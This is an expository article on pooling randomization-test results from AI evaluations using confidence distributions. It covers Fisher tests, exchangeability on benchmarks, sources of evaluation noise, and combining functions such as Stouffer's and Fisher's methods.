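# Pooling randomization-test results from separate AI evaluations with confidence distributions

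## What is random in an AI evaluation

AI evaluations measure what AI models can do, and most rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks called items. Software called a harness gives the items to a model and scores its answers. When several groups have evaluated the same models, a reader may want to combine their findings into one estimate with one margin of error. Statisticians call this meta-analysis, and *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (Cunen and Hjort, 2020) traces it to Karl Pearson in 1904. One version starts from the randomization test, which Ronald Fisher introduced in 1935 for experiments that assign treatments by chance. *Leveraging the Fisher randomization test using confidence distributions* (Luo, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2020) showed how to turn such a test into a confidence distribution, a function that gives the confidence intervals for an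 effect at every confidence level, and how to combine these functions from several independent experiments into one.

Suppose one laboratory reports that model X beats model Y on a coding benchmark, and another reports that X beats Y on a mathematics benchmark. Each gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one it got if the models did not differ. A reader choosing between X and Y wants one conclusion from the two reports, with an accurate margin of error. It is easy to calculate a combined number from any set of p-values, but whether that number means anything depends on where the chance in each result came from. Fisher's theory assumes it came from random assignment, which is not the case in most AI evaluations.

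### A randomization test with four people

Suppose an evaluation gives two of four programmers an AI assistant for an afternoon. Each programmer $i$ has two potential outcomes: $Y_i(1)$, the score with the assistant, and $Y_i(0)$, the score without it. The assistant's effect on programmer $i$ is $Y_i(1) - Y_i(0)$. Nobody can observe this effect, because each programmer works through the afternoon only once and so produces only one of the two scores.

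The experimenter draws two of four names from a hat to decide who gets the assistant. Ana and Ben get it and score 14 and 11. Cleo and Dan work without it and score 8 and 9. The first pair averages 12.5 and the second 8.5, a difference of 4 points.

Fisher's test starts from the sharp null hypothesis that the treatment changes every unit's outcome by exactly the same stated amount, often zero. *A paradox from randomization-based causal inference* (2014) credits the term to Donald Rubin and explains that the hypothesis is called sharp because it fills in every missing potential outcome. If the assistant changes nobody's score, Ana would have scored 14 without it and Dan would have scored 9 with it. If it adds exactly 3 points, Ana would have scored 11 without it and Dan 12 with it. Under either hypothesis, the potential outcomes are fixed and only the draw of names is random.

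The hat could have produced $4!/(2!\,2!) = 6$ pairs, all equally likely. Under the hypothesis of zero effect, each would have given a known result:

| Programmers with the assistant | Their mean | Mean of the others | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben (the actual draw) | 12.5 | 8.5 | +4 |
| Ana, Dan | 11.5 | 9.5 | +2 |
| Ana, Cleo | 11 | 10 | +1 |
| Ben, Dan | 10 | 11 | −1 |
| Ben, Cleo | 9.5 | 11.5 | −2 |
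| Cleo, Dan | 8.5 | 12.5 | −4 |

Only the actual draw gives a difference as high as +4, so the one-sided p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17. The two-sided p-value also counts the last row, where the difference is −4, so it is 1/3. With four people and two treated, no result could reach the customary 0.05, however good the assistant is. This procedure is the Fisher randomization test, which compares the observed result with the results every other possible random assignment would have given if the hypothesis were true.

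Bigger experiments have longer tables, and the analyst's table has to list the assignments that the experimenter's design could have produced. Dasgupta (2021), in *Some new insights on the Fisher randomization test*, gives an example of 12 schools, six of which introduce a performance bonus for teachers. Drawing six schools at random from all 12 has 924 possible outcomes. If the experimenter first splits the schools into two blocks by enrolment and draws three from each, there are 400. With six matched pairs and one school drawn from each pair, there are 64.

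The test doesn't require scores to follow a bell curve, Ana to resemble Dan, or the four of them to represent programmers in general. However, the hypothesis it tests, the sharp null, is narrow. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* (2018) contrasts the sharp null with a weak null, which restricts only the average effect. If an assistant raises two people's scores by 3 points each and lowers the other two people's scores by 3 points each, its average effect is zero, so the weak null is true and the sharp null is false.

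### Assignment, items and outputs

Random assignment does occur in AI evaluation. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) covers trials that randomly assign people to work with or without AI and measure their performance. Comparisons between two models can also use randomization. *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a design in which both models respond to a user's prompt, but the user sees and rates only one response, picked at random. The other response's rating is missing, like Ana's score without the assistant, so the random pick can support a Fisher test.

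The choice of questions is a separate source of chance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as random draws from an unseen "super-population", so that a different draw would have given a different score. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example in which one model gets 50 out of 100 true-or-false questions right, another gets 52, and both answer the same way every time. Rerunning the test would always reproduce the 2-point gap, but a new set of 100 questions would typically move a score by about 5 points, so the gap is weak evidence that the second model is better. This reasoning assumes that the questions are drawn at random. Miller calls the super-population hypothetical, and benchmark authors mostly write or collect the questions they can get, since there is no list of all possible coding problems, for example,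 to sample from.

Then there is the variation between repeated outputs. A language model usually picks its words with an element of chance, so it can pass an item on one run and fail it on the next. Write $x$ for a model's expected score on an item and $\sigma^2$ for the variance of its score on that item from run to run. Miller splits the variance of the average score over $n$ items into two parts:

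$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma^2]}{n}$$

If the expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first part of the variance, from items, is 1/12 and the second, from outputs, is 1/6. Averaging $K$ answers per item divides the second part by $K$ and leaves the first unchanged, so rerunning can remove at most two thirds of the variance in this example.

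Wang measured the noise from outputs and the noise from items across more than a hundred thousand pairs of models. When two models answer the same items, the noise from outputs is usually larger. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points to reach significance if the analyst treats their scores as independent. Comparing them item by item and averaging over repeated answers lowers that threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

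Which noise counts depends on the claim. Wang accepts output noise alone for a published set of driving-test questions, because those exact questions are what matter. A claim that X is the better programmer must also account for noise from the choice of items. This difference causes trouble when results are pooled. A laboratory that runs a benchmark ten times and reports the spread of the ten totals has measured only output noise, so its margin of error will probably look small. A laboratory that computes its margin across items has measured more of the noise and looks less precise. A method that weights studies by their stated precision will therefore give more weight to the first laboratory, because it left out item noise.

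### Why benchmarks need exchangeability

An ordinary benchmark comparison involves no random assignment. Both models answer every item, so both potential outcomes are observed. If each model always gives the same answer to the same item, the sharp null of no difference on any item needs no statistical test, because a single item that model X solves and model Y fails refutes it.

Yet benchmark papers do report permutation tests, and the calculation looks much like the table above. *evalci*, a software library for comparing models (Chandrahas, 2026), implements one that randomly flips the sign of each item's score difference. Its null hypothesis is that the two models are exchangeable on each item. Exchangeability within a study means that swapping the labels of the things compared leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged, so "X right, Y wrong" is as likely as "X wrong, Y right".

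*FDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents configure software environments, states this assumption openly. Its tasks fall into 14 families of related variants, and the test swaps the two models' labels for whole families at a time, which gives $2^{14} = 16{,}384$ patterns. In 24 of those patterns, the gap is at least as large as the observed gap between Gemini-3.6-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, so p is 0.0015. But nobody randomly assigned the labels before the agents ran, and one model's answers could never have been recorded under the other's name.

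Zhang and Zhao (2022) call this a quasi-randomization test in *What is a randomization test?*. "Permutation" refers to the algorithm, while "randomization" refers to a physical act by the experimenter, which an analyst cannot replace by shuffling at random afterwards. The literature has long confused the two terms, as Hemerik and Goeman (2019) also complain in *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea*.

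Shuffling something that was not randomized can give misleading results. Zhang and Zhao reanalysed an Australian trial that withdrew weekend health services from six hospital wards, one ward a month, in random order. Only the order was random, and there were 720 possible orders. With a simple difference in means, shuffling the order gave a p-value of 0.083 and a 90% interval from −0.09 to 0.72 for the effect on the logarithm of patients' length of stay. Shuffling the months of admission, which nobody had randomized, gave a p-value of zero to four decimal places and an interval from 0.13 to 0.24. Shuffling the wards gave an interval from 0.30 to 0.42. These last two intervals look precise, but they do not overlap. The wards had different specialties, and illness may vary with the season, so there was no good reason to think that either the wards or the months were interchangeable.

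Both models answer every benchmark item, so neither can end up with the easier half, which is one of the problems random assignment exists to solve. But a benchmark doesn't supply a known probability distribution for computing the p-value, so the analyst has to get one from the items or the outputs. That choice can determine whether the model labels are exchangeable. For example, model X might solve every algebra item and no geometry item, while model Y does the reverse, on a benchmark that is half algebra and half geometry. The labels are exchangeable if the items are random draws from such a mixture, because either model is equally likely to be the one that gets the next item right, but they aren't exchangeable on any item if the items are fixed.

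Rejecting the null also supports a weaker conclusion on a benchmark than in the trial with four programmers. In the trial, rejecting the sharp null of zero effect would point to the assistant, because only the draw decided who had it. On a benchmark, rejecting exchangeability shows that something separates the two columns of scores, which could be the model, a better prompt for X, or test questions that leaked into X's training data. Researchers can check the test's arithmetic by imposing exchangeability themselves. *Measured or Real?* (2026) did this by shuffling model labels within each item on four real benchmarks, which makes all the models equal by construction. It found at least one false difference in 5.0% to 7.0% of the shuffles, close to the intended 5%. This suggests that the software works as intended, but it doesn't show what causes a difference between two real models.

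### From one study to several

Two studies are independent when the chance variation in one doesn't help predict the chance variation in the other, which means the probability of any pair of results is the product of their separate probabilities. Trials that each make their own random draw meet this condition, but laboratories that use the same items may not, because items that happen to suit X will suit it in both places.

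Exchangeability between studies is an assumption about their true effects, not about swapping model labels on an item. Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, call the effects $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_k$ in $k$ studies exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering of the subscripts. In practice, this means judging, before seeing the results, that the effects may differ but there is no reason to expect any particular one to be the largest. Under broad conditions, they then behave like independent draws from one population of effects. A reader who already expects X's lead to be bigger in coding than in mathematics cannot judge the two laboratories' effects to be exchangeable. *Strengthening health technology assessment for cancer treatments in Europe* describes exchangeability between trials as unverifiable,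 even when every trial was properly randomized.

Combining confidence distributions for a common effect does not require a separate assumption that the effects are exchangeable, because reordering identical effects changes nothing. Singh, Xie and Strawderman (2005), in *Combining information from independent sources through confidence distributions*, require the distributions to be independent and to concern one parameter with one true value. A common effect is itself a strong assumption. Singh and colleagues warn that when some studies have a different true value, the combined function is no longer a confidence distribution, even approximately in large samples. Higgins and colleagues think a common effect is reasonable for sound studies of the same physical constant but seldom reasonable in medicine or social science.

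Evaluations can be pooled without assuming that they all share one effect. A random-effects analysis estimates the mean and spread of a population of effects. A fixed-effects analysis (plural, as distinct from "fixed-effect"), as *Addressing the estimation of standard errors in fixed effects meta‐analysis* describes it, lets the effects differ freely and estimates a precision-weighted average of the effects in the pooled evaluations.

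| Method | What it needs | What it delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher randomization test | Random assignment with known probabilities | A test of one stated effect in one study |
| Permutation test on a benchmark | Model labels exchangeable within each item or family; independence between items or families | A test of whether two sets of scores differ by more than chance |
| Combined confidence distributions, common effect | A valid confidence distribution from each study; independence; a common effect | Confidence intervals for that effect |
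| Fixed-effects meta-analysis | Independent estimates | A weighted average of these studies' effects |
| Random-effects meta-analysis | Independent estimates; exchangeability between studies | The mean and spread of a population of effects |

A reader therefore has five questions to answer before combining results from the two laboratories' reports on X and Y. The same questions apply to any set of AI evaluations.

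1. Was anything randomized? If not, the p-values depend on exchangeability, and somebody has to defend it.
2. Are the studies independent? Shared items are the obvious threat, but shared software or a shared automatic grader can also tie results together.
3. Do they share an estimand, the exact quantity a study is trying to estimate? Miller invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on one mathematics benchmark and trails by 2.7 on a multilingual one, with 95% intervals that do not overlap. The average of the two gaps is close to zero and describes neither.
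4. Is the treatment the same? A model's name can stay put while its version, prompt or harness changes. Chandrahas reanalysed a published table of nine models' scores whose source does not disclose whether one harness produced them all or whether some came from the vendors' own reports. No statistical test applied afterwards can correct for that.
5. Was everything reported? If a laboratory ran ten benchmarks and published the three on which X won, no combining function can put back the other seven.

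## Turning one randomization test into a confidence distribution

The test on the four programmers gave a p-value of 1/6 for the hypothesis that the assistant changes nobody's score. The experimenter can run the same test for an effect of 1 point, 2 points or any other amount, and plot the p-value against the amount tested. This plot, the p-value function, is nearly a confidence distribution. It isn't exactly one because a draw of names has a limited number of outcomes, but Luo and colleagues worked out how to still get valid confidence intervals from it.

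### The definition and its history

A confidence distribution is a function of the data, shaped like a probability distribution over the unknown effect. Write $H(\theta)$ for its height at $\theta$. Singh and colleagues set two conditions:

1. For any given data, $H$ is a continuous cumulative distribution function, so it rises from 0 to 1 as $\theta$ increases.
2. At the true value $\theta_0$, the height $H(\theta_0)$ varies from one repetition of the study to the next, and it follows a uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

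The second condition gives us confidence intervals because it means that $H(\theta_0)$ is below 0.05 in 5% of repetitions, below 0.30 in 30%, and so on. Let $L$ be the point where $H$ reaches 0.05. Because $H$ is rising, $L$ lies above the true value only when $H(\theta_0)$ is below 0.05, which happens 5% of the time. So $L$ is a 95% lower confidence limit, and the same reasoning gives a limit at any other level.

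For example, take 20 measurements from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean $\mu$, and suppose they average 0.11. Then

$$H(\mu) = \Phi\big(\sqrt{20}\,(\mu - 0.11)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. This curve reaches 0.05 at −0.26 and 0.95 at 0.48, which are the ends of a 90% confidence interval. It reaches 0.5 at 0.11, the natural estimate. Its height at zero, 0.31, is the p-value for testing whether $\mu$ is zero or less.

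The idea began with Fisher's "fiducial" argument of 1930. In this example, the gap between the sample average and $\mu$ has the same normal distribution whatever $\mu$ is. Fisher reversed this by treating $\mu$ itself as having a distribution around the average once the average was known. Critics found serious difficulties, including that $\mu$ is supposed to be a fixed number, and fiducial inference came to be called "Fisher's biggest blunder", as Hjort and Schweder (2017) recount in *Confidence Distributions and Related Themes*. Jerzy Neyman in 1941 and David Cox in 1958 kept the curve but treated it as a way of presenting confidence intervals, according to Cui and Xie's (2021) history in *Confidence Distribution and Distribution Estimation for Modern Statistical Inference*. Schweder and Hjort published the modern definition, with its uniformity condition, in 2002. In 2005 Singh and colleagues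 added a version in which uniformity holds only approximately, in large samples, and developed ways to combine the curves from several studies.

A Bayesian posterior distribution can look the same as a confidence distribution, but it has a different meaning. It combines a prior distribution with the data to give the probability that the parameter lies in some range. A confidence distribution uses no prior and treats the parameter as fixed. In the example, 90% is the share of data sets for which the method produces an interval containing $\mu$, not the probability that $\mu$ lies between −0.26 and 0.48. The two curves sometimes coincide, as they do here if the prior for $\mu$ is flat. Cui and Xie accept a posterior as a confidence distribution whenever its intervals have the right coverage, meaning that they contain the true value at the stated rate.

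### Testing every possible effect

To build the p-value functions, the analyst picks a candidate effect $\theta$ and fills in the missing outcomes on that assumption, as with Ana and Dan. Let $T_\theta(w)$ be the difference in means that assignment $w$ would then have produced, and $T_{\text{obs}}$ the observed difference. With $M$ equally likely assignments, the two one-sided p-values are

$$p^{+}(\theta) = \frac{\#\{w : T_\theta(w) \ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{M}, \qquad p^{-}(\theta) = \frac{\#\{w : T_\theta(w) \le T_{\text{obs}}\}}{M}.$$

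A small $p^{+}(\theta)$ means that the observed difference is surprisingly high for an effect of $\theta$, so the true effect is probably larger than $\theta$. If $p^{-}(\theta)$ is small, the true effect is probably smaller than $\theta$.

The 2020 preprint by Luo and colleagues works through an example with ten units and a true effect of 1. The five treated units score 2.00, 2.88, 2.52, 5.00 and 1.72, and the five untreated ones score 1.85, 2.27, 0.92, 3.37 and 1.15. The means are 2.824 and 1.912, a difference of 0.912. There are 252 ways to choose five units from ten. The preprint gives $p^{+}$ for five candidate effects, and the rest of this table follows from the same data:

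| Effect tested, $\theta$ | Assignments with a difference of 0.912 or more | $p^{+}(\theta)$ | Assignments with a difference of 0.912 or less | $p^{-}(\theta)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 0.004 | 252 | 1.000 |
| −1 | 3 | 0.012 | 250 | 0.992 |
| 0 | 33 | 0.131 | 221 | 0.877 |
| 1 | 141 | 0.56 | 112 | 0.444 |
| 3 | 249 | 0.988 | 4 | 0.016 |

The preprint reports a 95% interval of [0, 3], read from a plot of $p^{+}$, but both limits are wrong. The lower limit is where $p^{+}$ crosses 0.025. Since $p^{+}$ is 0.012 at −1 and 0.131 at 0, that limit lies between −1 and 0. The upper limit is where $p^{-}$ crosses 0.025, and it must be below 3 because $p^{-}$ has dropped to 0.016 by then.

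The exact limits can be found with algebra. *Fast Test Inversion for Resampling Methods* (2025) explains that the difference in means under each alternative assignment is a linear function of $\theta$ and equals the observed difference at a single value of $\theta$. Suppose the treated unit that scored 1.72 trades places with the untreated unit that scored 3.37. The difference in means stays at 0.912 if $\theta$ is 1.72 − 3.37 = −1.65 and is higher for any larger $\theta$. When several units trade places, the value of $\theta$ that leaves the difference unchanged is the average observed score of those leaving the treatment group minus the average observed score of those joining it.

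So $p^{+}$ is a step function that rises by 1/252 at each crossing point. The six lowest crossing points are −1.65, −1.37, −0.96, −0.85, −0.75 and −0.70. Counting the actual assignment too, $p^{+}$ rises from 6/252 (0.0238) to 7/252 (0.0278) at −0.70, so the lower limit is −0.70. The six highest crossing points are 4.08, 3.85, 3.15, 2.905, 2.73 and 2.725, so the upper limit is 2.725 by the same count. The correct 95% interval is therefore −0.70 to 2.725, which means these data are compatible with a moderately harmful treatment. The preprint's interval excludes that possibility.

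### Why the interval needs both functions

At the true effect, the filled-in outcomes are all correct, so the observed difference is a random pick from the 252 possible ones. If there are no ties, $p^{+}(\theta_0)$ is its rank from the top divided by 252. It can't be exactly uniform, because it only takes multiples of 1/252. The chance that it is 0.025 or less is 6/252, or 0.0238, and ties can make this chance smaller still. In general,

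$$P\big(p^{+}(\theta_0) \le a\big) \le a \quad \text{for every } a \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

A function with this property is a lower confidence distribution, and $p^{-}$ is one as well. Both are slightly conservative because the test statistic is discrete. The probability falls short of $a$ by at most the probability of the test statistic's most common value, which is 2/252 in this example.

Analysts used to take both limits from $p^{+}$, the lower one where it passes 0.025 and the upper one where it passes 0.975. This works for a continuous confidence distribution, but here $1 - p^{+}$ counts only the assignments with a difference strictly below the observed one, so it leaves out the actual assignment. In the ten-unit example, this shortcut would lower the upper limit from 2.725 to 2.555. Without ties, the resulting intervals miss the true effect whenever the observed difference ranks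 in the top six or the bottom seven, which is 13 times in 252, or 5.2%. The excess over 5% is small here, but it can be larger with fewer assignments or many ties.

Luo and colleagues therefore take the lower limit from $p^{+}$ and the upper limit from $p^{-}$, allowing each an error rate of 2.5% for a 95% interval. Together the errors total at most 5%, so the interval contains the true effect in at least 95% of random assignments. This holds for any number of units and any distribution of outcomes, as long as the effect is constant. In simulations of 19 pairs of experiments, with 5,000 repetitions each, the intervals from single experiments contained the true effect 94.4% to 95.6% of the time, which is about the range expected from simulation error if the true rate were 95%.

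In very small experiments, the guarantee can be useless. The count always includes the actual assignment, so $p^{+}$ and $p^{-}$ are always at least $1/M$. For the four programmers this minimum is 1/6, so the 95% interval is the whole number line.

### Sampling the assignments

Splitting 100 units into two equal groups allows about $10^{29}$ assignments, far too many to list. Analysts instead draw $K$ of them at random and use the proportion among those. Luo and colleagues use one such sample for the whole curve, and they prove a limit on its largest error at any $\theta$:

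$$P\Big(\sup_\theta \big|\hat p_K(\theta) - p^{+}(\theta)\big| > \varepsilon\Big) \le \min\{1,\ 4e^{-K\varepsilon^2/8}\}.$$

With 10,000 draws, the chance that the estimated curve is off by more than 0.05 anywhere is at most 0.18, and by more than 0.10, at most 0.000015. These bounds hold for any number of units. But an error of 0.05 is twice the 0.025 level the analyst uses to read off a 95% interval, and for errors smaller than about 0.033 the bound is 1, which is uninformative. The preprint's formula gives 479,318 as the number of draws needed to keep the error within 0.01 with 99% probability.

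The true error is much smaller than this bound suggests. If each assignment has one crossing point, the estimated curve is the proportion of sampled crossing points at or below $\theta$. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, a standard result for such proportions, replaces the right-hand side with $2e^{-2K\varepsilon^2}$. With 10,000 draws, the entire estimated curve is then within 0.014 of the true curve with 95% probability, and about 26,500 draws are enough instead of the preprint's 479,318.

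*Fast Conservative Monte Carlo Confidence Sets* (Glazer and Stark, 2024) avoids the approximation by counting the actual assignment along with the sampled ones. The p-value is then one plus the number of sampled differences at least as extreme as the observed one, divided by $K + 1$. This p-value is valid for any number of draws, and so are the intervals based on it, because coverage depends only on the test of the true effect. Using too few draws makes the intervals less precise. The correction also prevents p-values of zero. Luo and colleagues report a p-value of zero, based on a million draws, for an experiment in which 116 students had vocabulary training and 119 had mathematics training. The correction would have made it about one in a million and hardly changed their 95% interval for the effect on vocabulary scores, 7.24 to 10.72.

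### Which test statistics work

A randomization test is valid with any test statistic, but only some statistics guarantee a p-value function that never falls as $\theta$ increases. Luo and colleagues prove that a statistic guarantees this if it is "effect increasing", meaning that it never falls when outcomes under treatment go up and never rises when outcomes without treatment go up. The difference in means and the Wilcoxon rank sum both have this property. When $\theta$ increases, the filled-in outcomes under treatment go up and the filled-in outcomes without treatment go down, so the statistic cannot fall for any alternative assignment. The observed statistic uses no filled-in outcomes and does not change, so the count used to compute $p^{+}$ cannot fall either.

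Studentized statistics, which divide the difference in means by an estimate of its standard error, do not have this property. Zhu and Liu (2025), in *Rejoinder to Reader Reaction "On exact randomization-based covariate-adjusted confidence intervals"*, give an example with eight units, four of them treated, and an observed studentized difference of 3.85. If a treated unit that scored 2.13 swaps groups with an untreated unit that scored 0.80, the statistic for the new assignment rises above 3.85 at $\theta$ = 1.33 and drops back below it at $\theta$ = 2.27. At a large $\theta$, the two swapped units become outliers in their new groups. The standard error then grows as fast as the difference, so the statistic settles near 1.4. The same happens under many other assignments, so as $\theta$ increases without limit, $p^{+}$ ends up at 18/70, or 0.26, when it should approach 1.

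The effects that such a test does not reject may form two ranges with a gap between them. To handle this, Zhu and Liu solve a quadratic equation for each assignment to find every point where the curve jumps. They then move inwards from the far end until the p-value first exceeds the chosen level, so any gap further in stays inside the interval. In the eight-unit example, this gives a 95% lower limit of 0.61, the same as with the plain difference in means. With 100 units and 10,000 sampled assignments, computing one interval took them about 23 seconds.

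### Must the effect be the same for everyone?

All of these guarantees assume that the treatment changes every unit's outcome by the same amount. That is hard to believe of an AI assistant, which might save a novice hours and slow an expert down. For pass/fail scores the assumption fails almost completely, so *Fast Algorithms for Exact Confidence Intervals in Randomized Experiments with Binary Outcomes* (2026) instead tests every set of potential outcomes that fits the data. Neyman was already objecting in 1935, when he called the sharp null "uninteresting and academic", and Caughey, Dafoe and colleagues (2021), in *Randomization Inference beyond the Sharp Null*, quote similar, more recent complaints from Andrew Gelman and Luke Keele.

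Some defenders accept the criticism and use the test only to check whether a treatment had any effect. Others consider a constant effect a convenient approximation, no worse than the assumptions behind the alternatives. Neither reply helps a reader who wants a margin of error for the average effect when the effect varies between people.

Caughey and colleagues show that when a one-sided test with a suitable statistic, such as the difference in means, rejects an effect of exactly $c$ for everyone, it also rejects every hypothesis in which nobody's effect is larger than $c$. They call the hypothesis that nobody's effect is larger than $c$ a bounded null. The lower confidence limit is therefore a lower limit on the largest individual effect, and the upper confidence limit is an upper limit on the smallest. For example, they compared 20 people exposed to benzene with 20 similar people who were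 not, treating exposure as if it were random within the matched sample. The 90% lower limit for the effect on chromosome damage was 14.23, so at least one person's effect was that large, even if effects varied between people. An extension of the method shows, also with 90% confidence, that exposure harms at least 15 of the 40.

These results are exact even in small samples, but they place no limits on the average effect. The bounded reading of the ten-unit example is that the largest effect is at least −0.70 and the smallest is at most 2.725. Pooling is also harder, because two experiments can have the same average effect but very different largest effects, so their limits would not apply to the same quantity.

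The other answer is to test a hypothesis about the average effect directly, called a weak null. This test is not exact, because the average effect does not determine each unit's missing outcome, and *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs* (2026) accordingly claims control of the error rate only in large samples. The choice of statistic also matters. According to *Rejective Sampling, Rerandomization and Regression Adjustment in Survey Experiments* (2021), a test using the plain difference in means can reject a true average too often, however large the sample is. *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments* recommends a studentized statistic, which gives an exact test if the effect is constant and a conservative one in large samples if it is not. For experiments on matched pairs, *Randomization Inference* (2024) reports that a test without the right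 studentization is usually too conservative, and that studentizing corrects this in large samples.

Suppose 20 of 100 programmers get an assistant that has no effect on average but raises the standard deviation of scores from 1 to 3. The true standard error of the difference in means is between 0.55 and 0.65, depending on how each person's two potential outcomes are related. The randomization test pools everyone's scores, and since most of them come from the less variable group, it uses a standard error of only about 0.40. A two-sided test at the 5% level would therefore wrongly reject an average effect of zero about 15% to 22% of the time. A studentized test, which estimates the spread of each group separately, would do so about 1.5% to 4% of the time.

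Zhu and Liu point out a conflict between the two statistics. The difference in means guarantees a p-value function that keeps rising, but it can mislead about an average effect. The studentized statistic is reliable for averages in large samples, but its p-value function can fall in places.

With groups of equal size, there is a way out. The studentized statistic in the eight-unit example does not subtract the hypothesised effect from the difference in means. Suppose the analyst does subtract it, and call the result $d$. With $m$ units in each group, the studentized statistic is

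$$t = \frac{d}{\sqrt{\left(S - m d^2/2\right) / \big(m(m-1)\big)}},$$

where $S$ is the total sum of squares of the scores once the analyst has removed the hypothesised effect from the treated ones. For any given $\theta$, $S$ is the same under every assignment, so a larger $d$ always means a larger $t$. Both statistics therefore put the assignments in the same order and give the same p-value at every $\theta$. An experiment with equal groups can use the plain difference in means and get a p-value function that keeps rising, exact coverage if the effect is constant, and approximately valid coverage of the average effect in large samples if it is not. If the groups are unequal, the analyst still has to choose, and with only ten units nobody should rely on a large-sample result.

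## Combining two randomized experiments that share one effect

Suppose a second office repeats the trial of the AI assistant with four other programmers and its own draw of names. If the assistant adds the same number of points to everybody's score in both offices, each trial gives a p-value function for the same effect $\theta$, and an analyst can merge the two functions into one. Luo and colleagues proved that pooling randomization tests works for this case.

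### The general recipe

Singh and colleagues start with $m$ independent confidence distributions, $H_1, \dots, H_m$. For each candidate effect $\theta$, the analyst takes three steps:

1. Read off the height of each curve, $u_i = H_i(\theta)$.
2. Put the heights into a combining function $g_c(u_1, \dots, u_m)$. Any continuous function will do if it never falls when one of the heights rises.
3. Convert the result into a probability with $G_c$, where $G_c(x)$ is the chance that $g_c$ would be $x$ or less if the heights were independent random numbers spread uniformly between 0 and 1.

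The combined curve is therefore

$$H_c(\theta) = G_c\big(g_c(H_1(\theta), \dots, H_m(\theta))\big).$$

At the true effect, the heights are independent and uniform, so $G_c$ is the exact distribution of $g_c$. $H_c$ is therefore also uniform, which makes it a confidence distribution.

Most combining functions in use transform each height and add up the results:

$$g_c = w_1 F_0^{-1}(u_1) + \dots + w_m F_0^{-1}(u_m).$$

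The weights $w_i$ set how much each study counts, and $F_0^{-1}$ is the inverse of a cumulative distribution function $F_0$. With equal weights, different choices of $F_0$ give several well-known methods:

- **Stouffer's method** uses the standard normal distribution for $F_0$. A sum of $m$ independent standard normal variables has standard deviation $\sqrt{m}$, so the combined height is $\Phi\big(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\sum \Phi^{-1}(u_i)\big)$.
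- **Fisher's method** uses $F_0(x) = e^x$ for $x \le 0$. Its inverse is $\ln u$, so the method adds logarithms, which amounts to multiplying the heights. For uniform heights, $-2\sum \ln u_i$ has a chi-squared distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom, and the combined height is the chance that such a variable is at least as large as the observed sum.
- **The double-exponential method** uses two exponential curves back to back, so $F_0^{-1}(u)$ is $\ln(2u)$ for heights up to one half and $-\ln(2(1-u))$ above that.
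- **Edgington's method** uses the uniform distribution, so it simply adds the heights.

With two studies, each method has a short formula. The last two columns show what it gives for two pairs of one-sided p-values.

| Method | Combined height | 0.05 and 0.05 | 0.01 and 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stouffer | $\Phi\big((\Phi^{-1}(u_1)+\Phi^{-1}(u_2))/\sqrt{2}\big)$ | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Fisher | $q(1-\ln q)$, with $q = u_1u_2$ | 0.017 | 0.031 |
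| Double-exponential | $\tfrac12(1+t/2)e^{-t}$, if the sum is $-t \le 0$ | 0.017 | 0.030 |
| Edgington | $(u_1+u_2)^2/2$, if the sum is at most 1 | 0.005 | 0.130 |

Fisher's method and the double-exponential method give a small combined p-value when one study's p-value is very small, even if the other study found no evidence of an effect. Edgington's method does so only when both p-values are fairly small.

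Xie, Singh and Strawderman (2011), in *Confidence Distributions and a Unifying Framework for Meta-Analysis*, extended the recipe. Hannig and Xie (2012), in *A note on Dempster-Shafer Recombination of Confidence Distributions*, say the extended version covers almost every method of combining studies in current practice. For example, if each study has a normally distributed estimate with standard error $\sigma_i$, Stouffer's method with weights $w_i = 1/\sigma_i$ gives the usual common-effect meta-analysis, which averages the estimates with weights proportional to $1/\sigma_i^2$.

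Singh and colleagues recommend the double-exponential method for exact confidence distributions because of its Bahadur slope, the exponential rate at which the tails of the combined curve shrink as the samples grow. The method reaches the best possible rate in both tails, while Fisher's method does so only in the lower one. This result concerns the far tails in large samples, so it doesn't guarantee the narrowest 95% interval. According to the page for *gmeta*, Rutgers University's software package for these methods, the normal choice of $F_0$ usually gives the shortest intervals.

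### Why each end needs its own combined function

In a single randomization test, the lower limit has to come from $p^{+}$ and the upper limit from $p^{-}$. Combining several $p^{+}$ functions does not remove the need for the second function, so Luo and colleagues combine twice:

$$p^{+}_c(\theta) = G_c\big(g_c(p^{+}_1(\theta), \dots, p^{+}_m(\theta))\big), \qquad p^{-}_c(\theta) = G_c\big(g_c(p^{-}_1(\theta), \dots, p^{-}_m(\theta))\big).$$

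The lower 95% limit is where $p^{+}_c$ passes 0.025, and the upper limit is where $p^{-}_c$ does.

At the true effect, each study's $p^{+}$ is at or below any level $a$ with probability at most $a$, so it tends to be at least as large as a uniform random number. Since $g_c$ never falls when an input rises, the combined result tends to be at least as large as it would be with uniform inputs. So $p^{+}_c$ is a lower confidence distribution, and the same argument applies to $p^{-}_c$. As in a single experiment, the 95% interval has at least 95% coverage.

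This guarantee holds for experiments of any size, and the experiments can use different designs. It has these premises:

- Each experiment assigned the treatment at random, with known probabilities.
- The random assignments were independent of each other. Two laboratories that test models on the same questions may not meet the equivalent condition.
- The treatment changes every unit's outcome by the same $\theta$ in all the experiments. If the effects differ, there is no single true value for the interval to contain.
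- The test statistic gives p-value functions that move in one direction, as the difference in means does.
- The analyst chose the combining function and its weights without looking at the results.

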